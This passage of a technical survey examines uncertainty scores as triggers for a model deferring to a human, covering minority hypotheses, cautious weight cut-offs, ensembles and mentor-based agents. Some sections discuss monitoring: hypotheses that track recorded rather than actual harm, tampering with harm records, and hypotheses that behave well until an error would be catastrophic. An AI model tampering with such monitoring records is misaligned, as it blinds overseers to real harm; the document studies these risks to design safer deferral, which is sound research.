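*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also starts from a loss, and rejects the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as too simple for everything researchers want from it. People use "epistemic" for the entropy of the parameters, for mutual information and for the reduction in uncertainty that more data would bring. These quantities can differ widely. The paper defines reducible uncertainty as the present uncertainty minus the expected uncertainty after unlimited new data. This definition requires a loss,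 a learning method and a rule for gathering the data, but no axioms.

### Mutual information as a forecast of what data will do

On that definition, mutual information only estimates the reducible part. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty under a Bayesian model's posterior, assuming that unlimited data would reveal the true hypothesis. This estimate can be badly wrong when the model has been given little data.

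If a model has a uniform prior on a fair coin's chance of heads and the first toss is heads, the predicted chance of heads becomes 2/3. The total entropy is then 0.92 bits and the mutual information is 0.20 bits, so the expected long-run entropy is 0.72 bits. The entropy will instead rise to 1 bit as more tosses move the predicted chance of heads to 1/2. The forecast is correct on average over coins drawn from the prior, but not for this coin. In simulations with a fair coin and with Gaussian data, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that these errors were large after a few observations and shrank as the number of observations grew to 1,000.

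The classifiers that Wimmer and colleagues trained allow a similar check. The next table compares mutual information at 1% of the training data with the actual fall in total entropy between 1% and 100%.

| Dataset and source of hypotheses | Mutual information at 1% | Actual fall in total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, separate networks | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR10, Laplace approximation | 0.21 | 0.78 |
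| MNIST, separate networks | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, Laplace approximation | 0.77 | 0.68 |

In three of the four cases, mutual information was less than 40% of the actual fall in entropy. For CIFAR10 with separate networks, a forecast that all of the initial entropy (0.94) would disappear would have been much more accurate. Neither method applies Bayes' rule exactly, so these results do not test the formula alone.

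Mutual information still works better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label, even where it is the worse forecast. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests that this is because mutual information tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next label, and active learning usually looks only a few labels ahead.

### Epistemic uncertainty that training data cannot reduce

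Defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of uncertainty can fail even when the posterior is exactly right. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this with an example in which a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training labels are all fair coin tosses, and the bit determines the label only for a second kind of input, which is absent from the training data. For those inputs, mutual information stays at 1 bit until someone labels one of them, then falls to zero.

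Measured by mutual information, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. By the textbook definition it would have to be aleatoric, because more training data do not reduce it, but anyone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty. One could answer that some kind of data would reduce it. The paper accepts this but points out that whether uncertainty is "reducible" then depends on which data one can collect.

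The result also holds when the labels are noisy. If the label matches the hidden bit 90% of the time, the mutual information stays at 0.53 bits with any amount of ordinary training data, but ten labelled examples of the second kind bring it below 0.01 bits on average. If only a small fraction of the training data is of the second kind, the total number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

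New data can even create mutual information. Two independent fair bits, one hidden and one the label, have zero mutual information because knowing the hidden bit does not help to predict the label. If a sensor then reports whether the two bits are equal, each bit determines the other and their mutual information rises to 1 bit, although the label is as uncertain as before.

Alamri and colleagues trained classifiers on a problem with a curved boundary between the classes. A model restricted to straight boundaries remained more uncertain than the true probabilities justified, and extra data did not help. With 20,000 training examples, networks with one or two hidden units had the same problem, but wider networks did not. Alamri and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by Sale and others defends the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by arguing that it always depends on what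 a given setup allows to change.

For deferral, what matters is whether the doctor can find out the hidden fact, and not whether more training data would reveal it.

### The axioms a trigger needs

A trigger only has to rank inputs by how much deferral would help. When the person taking over sees the same input as the model, that benefit is at most the expected regret. Expected regret has the form G(m) − E[G(p)], where G is now the lowest expected loss of any available decision. Comparing it with the axioms shows which ones a trigger must satisfy.

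Regret always satisfies A1 and the weak version of A3. The expected loss of each decision is linear in p, so the minimum over decisions is concave and the argument from Jensen's inequality applies. Mutual information and variance also satisfy both axioms. Regret satisfies A0 too, but this is unnecessary for a trigger, because adding the same constant to the score and the threshold doesn't change which cases are deferred.

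The strict version of A3 is too strong. Suppose we replace a hypothesis that gives disease a probability of 20% with two equally weighted hypotheses that give it 10% and 30%. Mutual information rises from 0 to 0.047 bits. But if treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, it is not worthwhile under either hypothesis, so learning which is true would not change the decision.

A2 would make a deferral trigger worse, because a measure of conflict suits deferral better than a measure of ignorance. If errors in both directions are equally bad, a model with the uniform posterior is wrong half of the time, and someone who knew the true chance would be wrong a quarter of the time. If the posterior instead puts half of its weight on 0 and half on 1, the model is still wrong half of the time, but someone who knew the true chance would never be wrong. Deferring to that person therefore prevents twice as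 many errors in the second case. A trigger that satisfies A2 cannot rank the second case higher, and the volume score ranks it far lower.

Whether A4 and A5 are desirable depends on how bad each error is. Suppose leaving a diseased patient untreated has a loss of 9 and treating a healthy one has a loss of 1. The decision is then hardest for a patient with a 10% chance of disease, because either choice has an expected loss of 0.9. At 50%, treatment has an expected loss of only 0.5. The expected loss of the best decision falls as the probability rises from 10% to 50%, contrary to A4. A5 fails even when both errors are equally bad. Two equally weighted hypotheses that put the chance of disease at 40% and 60% give a regret of 0.1. Shifting them to 60% and 80% reduces the regret to zero, because the same decision is then best under both.

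Because the uniform posterior scores low, a model with a uniform prior and no data would never defer at a threshold of 0.3 bits, although it would be wrong half of the time. The gap between this score and the maximum grows with the number of labels. For a uniform posterior over all possible distributions on 1,000 labels, mutual information is 0.61 bits out of a possible 9.97. The low score is reasonable if the person taking over has only the same input, since even someone who knew the true distribution would name the right label less than 1% of the time. But if the person taking over can look up the answer, deferral prevents almost every error. Total entropy is at its maximum in this case, so it would trigger deferral where mutual information might not.

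## When do these scores stay low although the hypotheses disagree?

Mutual information, variance and expected disagreement can all be close to zero for a patient who should be treated under one hypothesis and sent home under another. Errors in the posterior or hypotheses missing from the model's set can cause this, but it can also happen when the posterior is exact and the set includes the true hypothesis, as in the examples below.

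### A hypothesis with little weight

Suppose hypotheses with 99% of the posterior weight give a patient no chance of disease, and a minority hypothesis with the other 1% gives a 100% chance. Mutual information is then only 0.081 bits. If all the other hypotheses agree with each other, we can learn from a label only about whether the minority hypothesis is true. The entropy of that yes-or-no question is h(e), where e is the weight of the minority hypothesis and h is the entropy of a two-way split. Mutual information therefore cannot exceed h(e), whatever the minority hypothesis predicts, and it reaches h(e) only if a single label is enough to determine whether that hypothesis is true. In the next table, the minority hypothesis always has a weight of 1%, and the treatment cut-off is 50%.

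| Majority and minority predictions | Mutual information (bits) | Variance score | Expected disagreement | Expected pairwise divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0.081 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | Infinite |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.076 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.20 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.0012 | 0.0004 | 0.0198 | 0.0023 |

Mutual information is about 70 times lower when the hypotheses' predictions are 40% and 60% than when they are 0% and 100%, although the hypotheses lead to opposite decisions in both cases. Of the three scores, only expected disagreement stays the same.

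No positive threshold on any of these three scores reproduces the unanimity rule for every posterior, because the score always falls below the threshold when the minority hypothesis has a small enough weight. At a weight of one in a million, even a flat contradiction produces only 0.00002 bits of mutual information. With a threshold of zero, mutual information and variance would make the model defer on predictions of 10% and 20%, although both hypotheses favour "healthy". Expected disagreement with a threshold of zero is exactly the unanimity rule, but with noisy labels no hypothesis's weight ever reaches zero, so the model might never stop deferring.

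Deferring when the score exceeds a positive threshold can be equivalent to deferring unless the hypotheses are unanimous, if their weights have a known minimum. Suppose 1,024 equally likely hypotheses each assign probability 1 to one label. If only one disagrees with the rest, the mutual information is 0.011 bits. Eliminating hypotheses only increases the weight of those that remain, so a threshold of 0.01 bits makes the model defer whenever any two of them disagree.

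A low score may be appropriate for a single decision. If all misdiagnoses are equally bad, the expected regret is 0.01 when the hypotheses predict 0% and 100%, and 0.002 when they predict 40% and 60%. Sending such a patient to a doctor is worthwhile only if the doctor's time costs very little or the stakes are unusually high.

Expected pairwise divergence, which Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to mutual information, gives the minority more influence, but usually not much more. For predictions of 0.1% and 99.9%, it is 2.6 times the mutual information when the minority has a weight of 1%. As the weight falls further, both scores shrink in proportion to it and the ratio approaches 2. However, a prediction of exactly zero can make the pairwise divergence infinite. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compare nine related measures in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive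 Uncertainty* and note that only comparison with the mixture guarantees a finite score. A trigger based on pairwise divergence therefore treats 99.9% and 100% very differently, although few models can reliably distinguish them.

### Errors that never produce a label

Now suppose that for each of the next 1,000 patients, hypotheses with 99% of the weight predict "healthy" and the same minority hypothesis gives disease a probability of 1. Each patient has a 1% chance of a misdiagnosis, but the errors would all occur together. There is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000, rather than about ten errors scattered among the patients.

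The errors can accumulate because the model learns a diagnosis only when it defers. If 0.081 bits is below the threshold, the model never defers, so it receives no labels and the minority hypothesis still has a weight of 1% at the thousandth patient. Scoring all 1,000 patients together would not raise the mutual information between the hypotheses and the labels above 0.081 bits, because one label already reveals everything the others could about the hypotheses. Yet deferring on the first patient would prevent ten misdiagnoses on average.

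Noise makes the problem harder to fix. If the majority hypothesis predicts 40% and the minority hypothesis predicts 60%, one positive label raises the minority's weight from 1% to only about 1.5%. If the minority hypothesis is true, it takes about 113 labels on average to raise its weight to 99%. Without any labels, there is a 1% chance that the model makes about 200 more errors over the 1,000 patients than it would using the true hypothesis.

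Li and colleagues give an example of a learner that never corrects a wrong estimate. An agent repeatedly chooses one of three paths. Each step on a path has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent starts with the middle path, which costs 13, and fits weights that explain the costs it observed. With these weights, it predicts that the other two paths cost 14 each, so it keeps taking the middle path and never discovers that the top one costs 12.

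A learner that checks which costs the data determine does better. The observed costs determine that the bottom path costs 14, but they leave one feature on the top path undetermined, so the learner tries the top path next and finds that it has the lowest cost. With three features, the learner can take a suboptimal path at most three times.

The problem disappears when labels arrive anyway, as when untreated patients come back with symptoms. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) covers this case for a majority vote among N hypotheses that predict with certainty. Every error eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the vote errs at most log₂ N times, or 10 times for 1,024 hypotheses. If the hypotheses have unequal weights and the true one starts at 1%, the vote errs at most six times. In the example with 1,000 patients, the first error would eliminate the majority, and there would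 be no second error.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that receives information only when it asks a mentor. In each round, its action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and it aims to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds. They prove that, in general, a learner that asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

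The positive result needs two further assumptions. First, when an action the mentor chose for one input is used for another, the loss of safety must be at most proportional to the distance between the inputs. Second, the mentor's behaviour must come from a known class that can be learned in the ordinary setting, where the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction. Under these conditions, the algorithm's rate of asking and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both tend to zero. The algorithm has no posterior, so it cannot neglect a hypothesis because of its low probability. Its caution depends on the distance between a new input and those the mentor has already handled, so the choice of distance is important.

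### Agreement on the wrong variable

Each score measures disagreement only about the variable being predicted. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses both give a patient a 95% chance of an infection that doctors treat with penicillin. Under one hypothesis the patient tolerates penicillin, and under the other it causes a severe allergic reaction. Every disagreement score for the diagnosis is zero, but the mutual information between the hypotheses and the reaction is 1 bit. More labelled diagnoses would leave the hypotheses' weights unchanged, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

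A program that scores disagreement about its next action can also miss disagreement among its hypotheses. If every hypothesis leads to penicillin, expected disagreement is zero, even if the hypotheses predict different outcomes. This is harmless if penicillin is the best available option under every hypothesis, but not if the hypotheses only predict what a doctor would prescribe, or if deferral would add an option that the program lacks, such as another antibiotic.

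Scoring the harm itself may not solve this problem, because the data about harm may not distinguish the hypotheses either. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare a hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when a monitoring system records harm. While the recording works, the two hypotheses assign the same probability to each record, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value. If the recording fails, the data favour the hypothesis about records, which is the wrong one to rely on for predicting harm.

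Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both hypotheses under consideration by setting a very low cut-off on posterior weight. If the hypothesis about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, a cautious rule can block the first attempt to tamper. Blocking the first attempt matters because the rule only works while both hypotheses are still under consideration.

### How weighting limits the number of deferrals

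The main argument for ignoring small minorities is that otherwise a model may defer too often to be useful. A threshold on mutual information comes with a limit on the number of deferrals. Each time the model defers and receives a label, the entropy of the posterior weights falls on average by the mutual information, which exceeds the threshold t. By the chain rule for entropy, these expected reductions add up, and their sum cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. Therefore

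expected number of deferrals ≤ (entropy of the prior) / t

A prior spread evenly over 1,024 hypotheses has an entropy of 10 bits. With a threshold of 0.081 bits, the model defers at most about 123 times on average, however many patients it sees.

The average is over truths drawn from the model's own prior, so a particular truth can require more deferrals. But if each hypothesis predicts one of two labels with certainty, each deferral at this threshold eliminates at least 1% of the remaining hypotheses, so the model defers fewer than 300 times even in the worst case.

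*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses the same budget for an agent that hands control to a human mentor for whole episodes. The agent does this with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. An episode's contribution to learning is then at least proportional to the square of that probability, since the agent gains the information only if it hands over control. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, so the squared probabilities have a finite sum and the mentor takes over less and less often. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) spells out this step of the proof, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses a similar rule for another agent with a mentor.

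The unanimity rule can lead to far more deferrals. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a set of inputs of which exactly one is positive. With 1,024 scans, there are 1,024 hypotheses, each marking a different scan as the only diseased one. On every new scan, one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, so a learner that requires unanimity may defer 1,023 times. If it sees the scans in a fixed order and each is equally likely to be the diseased one, it defers about 512 times on average.

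A trigger with a threshold of 0.081 bits would never defer on these scans, because each disagreement produces only 0.011 bits, so it would miss the one diseased scan. Requiring unanimity would prevent that error, but is worthwhile only if a missed disease is more than about 500 times as bad as a deferral. However, if the same patient keeps returning and labels arrive only after deferral, the trigger will miss the disease every time.

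Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of deferrals. In the simplest version of their rule for 1,024 hypotheses, the learner defers if at least 32 hypotheses dissent and otherwise follows the majority. Each deferral before the first mistake eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so at most 32 such deferrals can occur. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, so the learner can then require unanimity and defer at most 30 more times. Adjusting the threshold as the set shrinks lowers the maximum number of deferrals from about 60 to about 45. Allowing two mistakes lowers it to about 30. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) extends the analysis to infinite sets of hypotheses.

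These guarantees hold only if the learner receives the true label after every prediction, including those it made without deferring. Otherwise it could repeat its one permitted mistake indefinitely without being corrected. The entropy limit holds even when labels arrive only after deferral, but it does not bound the errors on cases that the model decides itself.

### Can a rule ignore only harmless minorities?

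Ideally, a trigger would ignore a dissenting minority when it is wrong and defer when it is right. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post by Michael Cohen, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which no rule can do this. There are N hypotheses and N decisions, and a different hypothesis dissents on each decision. The dissenter is wrong on every decision but one. On that one, the dissenter is the true hypothesis and all the others recommend a catastrophic action. The predictions and weights don't show in advance which decision this is, so a learner that must avoid the catastrophe has to ask about all N.

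Christiano concluded that the number of questions can grow in inverse proportion to the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen agreed but considered this case unrealistic, arguing that in practice most wrong hypotheses would fail on the first few observations, not one at a time. If each label removes half of the remaining weight, ten labels are enough to find the true hypothesis among 1,024. This seems right for hypotheses that are wrong in ordinary ways, but Christiano was concerned with hypotheses that predict well until an error would be catastrophic, and early observations do not eliminate those.

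Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a rule for that case. It assumes that the dangerous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. For each of two answers, the learner adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that support it and still fit the data. The learner acts if one answer's total is larger by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks. When it acts, the dangerous hypotheses cannot have changed the outcome, because the same answer would lead without them.

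For hypotheses that predict with certainty, Kosoy estimated that the rule requires about log (1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 17 when ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. Christiano accepted that the rule solves the problem for people who behave deterministically, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless. The rule also assumes that safe hypotheses remain safe when they outvote each other, so it protects against a small group of dangerous hypotheses but not against a majority that is wrong.

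### Knows-what-it-knows learning

Li and colleagues' "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework gives a minority hypothesis the same influence as any other until the data count against it. For noise-free labels, this is the unanimity rule. For noisy labels, a KWIK learner must give probabilities within ε of the true ones or answer "I don't know". The probability that it ever violates this requirement must be at most δ, and the number of times it answers "I don't know" must be bounded.

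With two hypotheses, the learner averages their predictions if they are close enough. Otherwise it asks for the label and adds each hypothesis's squared error to a running total. Once it has enough labels, it discards the hypothesis with the larger total. If the predictions are always 40% and 60%, a bound by Li and colleagues implies that after 600 labels, the true hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of having the larger total. This calculation doesn't use prior weights, so the result is the same even if one hypothesis has a prior weight of 1%.

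A larger set requires more comparisons. For K hypotheses, the number of deferrals is of the order of

(K / ε²) ln (K / δ)

and *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) obtains the same order for hypotheses whose predictions can depend on the whole history. For 1,024 hypotheses with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about a million. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of hypotheses, whereas the limit for a threshold on mutual information grows with its logarithm.

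KWIK guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses. This suits deferral, because a model's past decisions can affect which cases it sees next. But the guarantees require the true hypothesis to be in the hypothesis set and a label to follow every deferral. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) also points out that storing the remaining hypotheses can take exponential memory.

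### Cut-offs on posterior weight

A compromise is to require agreement only among hypotheses whose weight is above a cut-off. Cohen and colleagues do this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the cut-off is α. Their program takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any retained hypothesis gives it.

For the 1,000 patients with a 1% minority, an α of 0.0001 keeps the minority hypothesis under consideration. It and the other hypotheses predict opposite labels with certainty, so the lowest probability of either label across the hypotheses is zero and the program defers on the first patient. That patient's label rules out one side, and the program handles the other 999 patients without an error. If the predictions are instead 40% and 60%, the program defers 20% of the time and, if the majority is right, rules out the minority hypothesis after about 57 labels,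 or roughly 285 patients.

This rule is safe only if the true hypothesis stays above the cut-off. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the next label y a probability of p(y), and the mixture gives it m(y). Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by p(y)/m(y), so it multiplies the reciprocal of that weight by m(y)/p(y). The average of this factor over labels drawn from p is

Σ p(y) × m(y)/p(y) = Σ m(y) ≤ 1

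The reciprocal therefore never increases on average, which limits the chance of a large increase. Bengio and colleagues use this to show that the true hypothesis's weight has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior value. If the weight starts at 1%, for example, it has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.01%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of never being excluded, where w is its prior weight. In their simulation of a travel agent's assistant, the chance of ever excluding it was below one in a hundred million if all hypotheses started with equal weights.

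Their limit on deferrals is much weaker. The expected sum of the cubed deferral probabilities is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

For the simulation, the theorem's bound on the number of deferrals is about 10⁵⁰, although the assistant deferred about 487 times per run. The theorem proves that deferral eventually becomes rare, but it doesn't help predict a doctor's workload. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on α "unfortunate" and do not know whether it can be improved.

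They also prove that an event that is extremely unlikely when the human acts remains unlikely when the program takes over, provided that the program still considers the true hypothesis and the environment responds to both in the same way. All of these results require that the set of hypotheses include the true one and that α be well below its prior weight. A designer who overestimates that weight may set α too high and lose these guarantees.

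*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a different cut-off. Its agent takes hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a hypothesis and a model of the mentor at random from the posterior. It defers if, under that pair, the mentor would do better than the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin.

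Suppose a single hypothesis has 99% of the weight and a minority has the other 1%. At β = 0.95, the agent ignores the minority because the larger hypothesis already covers enough of the weight. The agent considers the minority only if β is at least 0.99. The rule with α depends on the minority's own share instead, and keeps the minority whenever α is at most 0.01.

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferral tends to zero. For any event in a broad class, there is also a β at which the agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The designer does not have to describe the event to the agent. But the result again requires the true hypothesis to be in the set, and the posterior and the worst case are generally intractable to compute.

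### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply a weight cut-off directly to harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. Averaging their forecasts works well if the correct member is in the majority. If that member may be in the minority, the committee's highest forecast of harm is a safe upper bound. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues take the maximum only over those that pass the cut-off with α. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm does not exceed this maximum for any action at any time.

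Suppose hypotheses with 99% of the weight give an action a 1% chance of harm, and a hypothesis with the remaining 1% gives it a 90% chance. The mixture gives a 1.9% chance, and the mutual information is only 0.05 bits. A rule that rejects actions with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this action if it used the mixture, but reject it if it used the maximum across hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that does not need α. It uses the hypothesis with the greatest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The bound holds once the model has seen enough independent data from a fixed source, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough. Before then, it can miss the minority. In the example, if the majority is a single hypothesis, its product is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the minority's is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090, so the rule picks the majority hypothesis and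 puts the risk at 1%.

A third bound holds at all times and does not require independent data, but it divides the largest product by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If that prior weight is 1% and δ is 5%, the bound in the example is 19.8, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten known features, and its average reward depended on which of them counted. The agent began with equal weights on all 1,024 possible combinations of features that counted. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a certain level, so high-reward arms were also dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each rule blocked arms whose estimated chance of explosion was too high.

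The results over 10,000 episodes show no clear advantage for caution. With α close to 0, the rule based on the maximum blocked almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like the mixture, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guarantee applies only when α is below 1/1,024, the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

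The test left out two features that matter for deferral, missing feedback and a person to ask. The agent saw a reward after every action, and if a rule blocked every arm, the episode ended. A person who could take over in those cases would make a low α less wasteful and provide labels that eliminate overcautious hypotheses. But some hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the caution these hypotheses cause, though they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one possible solution.

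## What happens when the posterior is only approximated?

The examples so far used exact posterior weights. For neural networks, developers instead treat a small sample of networks as draws from the posterior. If the draws leave out a hypothesis, the measured disagreement doesn't include how its predictions differ from the others. The networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

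### Substitutes for the posterior

The common substitutes for the exact posterior are deep ensembles (networks trained separately from different random starting values), Monte Carlo dropout (one network run repeatedly with random neurons switched off) and Laplace approximations (draws from a Gaussian around one network's parameters). Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, note that a Laplace approximation often covers a single peak of the posterior, while an ensemble may reach several. But an ensemble weights each peak by how often training ends there, which may differ from the peak's weight in the posterior.

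*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* works out the difference exactly for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the parameters then fit noise-free data perfectly. Training changes only the combinations of parameters that affect the training predictions and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The variance score of the ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of

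(α/τ)²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting values and τ is that of the prior. If a developer doubles the starting values, the score quadruples, although the data are the same. The factor is the same for every input, so it makes fixed thresholds unreliable but does not change the ranking.

Training several networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some developers train one network most of the way and then continue training several copies separately. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much this reduces disagreement in small models that predict text one character at a time. Their fitted curve implies that copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independently trained networks, and that copies that separate with a tenth of the training left disagree about 82% less.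 LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

### The chance of missing a rare hypothesis

Even perfect draws from the posterior can miss a hypothesis. If a minority hypothesis has a weight of 1%, ten draws include it with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

It takes 299 draws from the posterior to have a 95% chance of including a hypothesis with a weight of 1%, and about three million for a weight of one in a million. An ensemble of ten is therefore too small for the cautious rules of the previous section, which keep every hypothesis whose posterior weight is above a small cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the same chance of including a hypothesis at the cut-off would take about 30,000 draws.

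If the minority hypothesis gives a patient a 100% chance of disease and all the others give 0%, the exact mutual information is 0.081 bits, as before. With ten draws, the estimate is zero nine times out of ten. Otherwise it is at least 0.469 bits, because drawing the minority hypothesis even once gives it 10% of the weight. The average estimate is 0.046 bits, 43% below the exact value. Every threshold between 0 and 0.469 bits leads to deferral on the same samples.

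Developers usually train an ensemble once and use it for every patient, so there is a 90% chance that this minority hypothesis never causes a deferral, however many patients the ensemble is used for. If the model instead drew ten new hypotheses for each patient, the minority hypothesis would cause its first deferral at about the tenth patient on average, and the doctor's diagnosis would show whether it was right. Monte Carlo dropout makes new draws for each patient, but it draws from an approximate posterior that may not contain the minority hypothesis.

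### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed that disagreement among even a large number of networks can disappear if one first averages their predictions in groups. Suppose a developer divides many networks into sub-ensembles of M networks each, averages the predictions within each sub-ensemble and compares the averages. If the predictions of single networks have variance v, the averages have variance v/M, which tends to zero as M grows.

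For example, suppose half of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that give disease a probability of 0% and half on hypotheses that give it 100%. The mutual information between the choice of network and the label is 1 bit. With sub-ensembles of ten networks in place of single networks, it averages 0.077 bits, and with sub-ensembles of 100 it averages 0.007 bits. The hypotheses still disagree just as much, but every large sub-ensemble approximates the same predictive mixture, so it predicts about 50%. By the chain rule, the total mutual information is the sum of the disagreement between sub-ensembles and the disagreement within them, so most of the disagreement is now within the sub-ensembles.

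Kirsch demonstrated this on a regression problem with four training points, using ten sub-ensembles. As each grew from one network to 64, the disagreement between them shrank, even far from the training points. In a second experiment, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell, and it became slightly worse at distinguishing those photographs from ordinary CIFAR10 images. Part of the fall comes from estimation error, because mutual information estimated from only two groups is too low by roughly half.

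### Disagreement between large networks

Kirsch suggests that a large network may behave like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. A set of large networks would then resemble a set of ensembles, and their predictions would show too little disagreement.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied their width. Wider networks were about as accurate, but their mutual information was lower on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. It was still slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits. If a developer copied a threshold from a narrow network to a wide one, the model would defer too rarely, but resetting the threshold to give the same coverage could fix this.

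Kirsch also searched a single wide network for ten sub-networks that each classified digits well while using different parts of the original. Their mutual information was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. This fits the idea of an internal ensemble, but the search rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that the results do not prove internal averaging causes the fall.

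Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later tested ensembles of language models. They measured disagreement as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their combined prediction, which is the part of the error that combining them removes. Any loss that remains beyond the unavoidable noise is an error that the combined prediction still makes, and disagreement does not reveal it:

average excess loss of the members = disagreement + excess loss of the combined prediction

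In families of publicly available models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by 24–37%. Mutual information showed a similar trend. The hidden error fell faster, by 42–53%, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total error. Unlike the estimate of disagreement, the estimate of the hidden error depends on an uncertain estimate of the noise. These results confirm that larger models disagree less, but the decline is gradual, and the results do not show that the scores become less informative.

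Low disagreement is more worrying when it stays low as errors increase. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for networks that process graphs, such as maps of connected traffic sensors. Separately trained networks had different parameters but made nearly the same predictions. Errors grew on inputs that differed from the training data, and the ensemble improved the log loss on those inputs by less than 3%.

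Networks can also agree because training has worked as intended. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* tests this on the noisy version of its hidden-bit example, where the exact mutual information stays at 0.53 bits. A network trained on many simulated cases minimizes its log loss by predicting 50%, the average of the 10% and 90% that the two values of the bit imply. In ensembles of eight such networks, mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Each network had learned to predict the average, so comparing the networks could not reveal that the two values of the bit imply different predictions. This does not apply to a classifier trained on a single dataset, because its training does not average over possible values of the hidden bit.

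### Networks that learn the same wrong rule

When two rules fit the training data equally well, an exact posterior keeps their weights in the same ratio as in the prior, but separately trained networks may all learn the same rule. In a medical example from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated. An ensemble does not necessarily help, because every member has the same bias towards simple rules. If all the members look for the drain, they will agree that an untreated patient is healthy, and no disagreement score will send the X-ray to a doctor.

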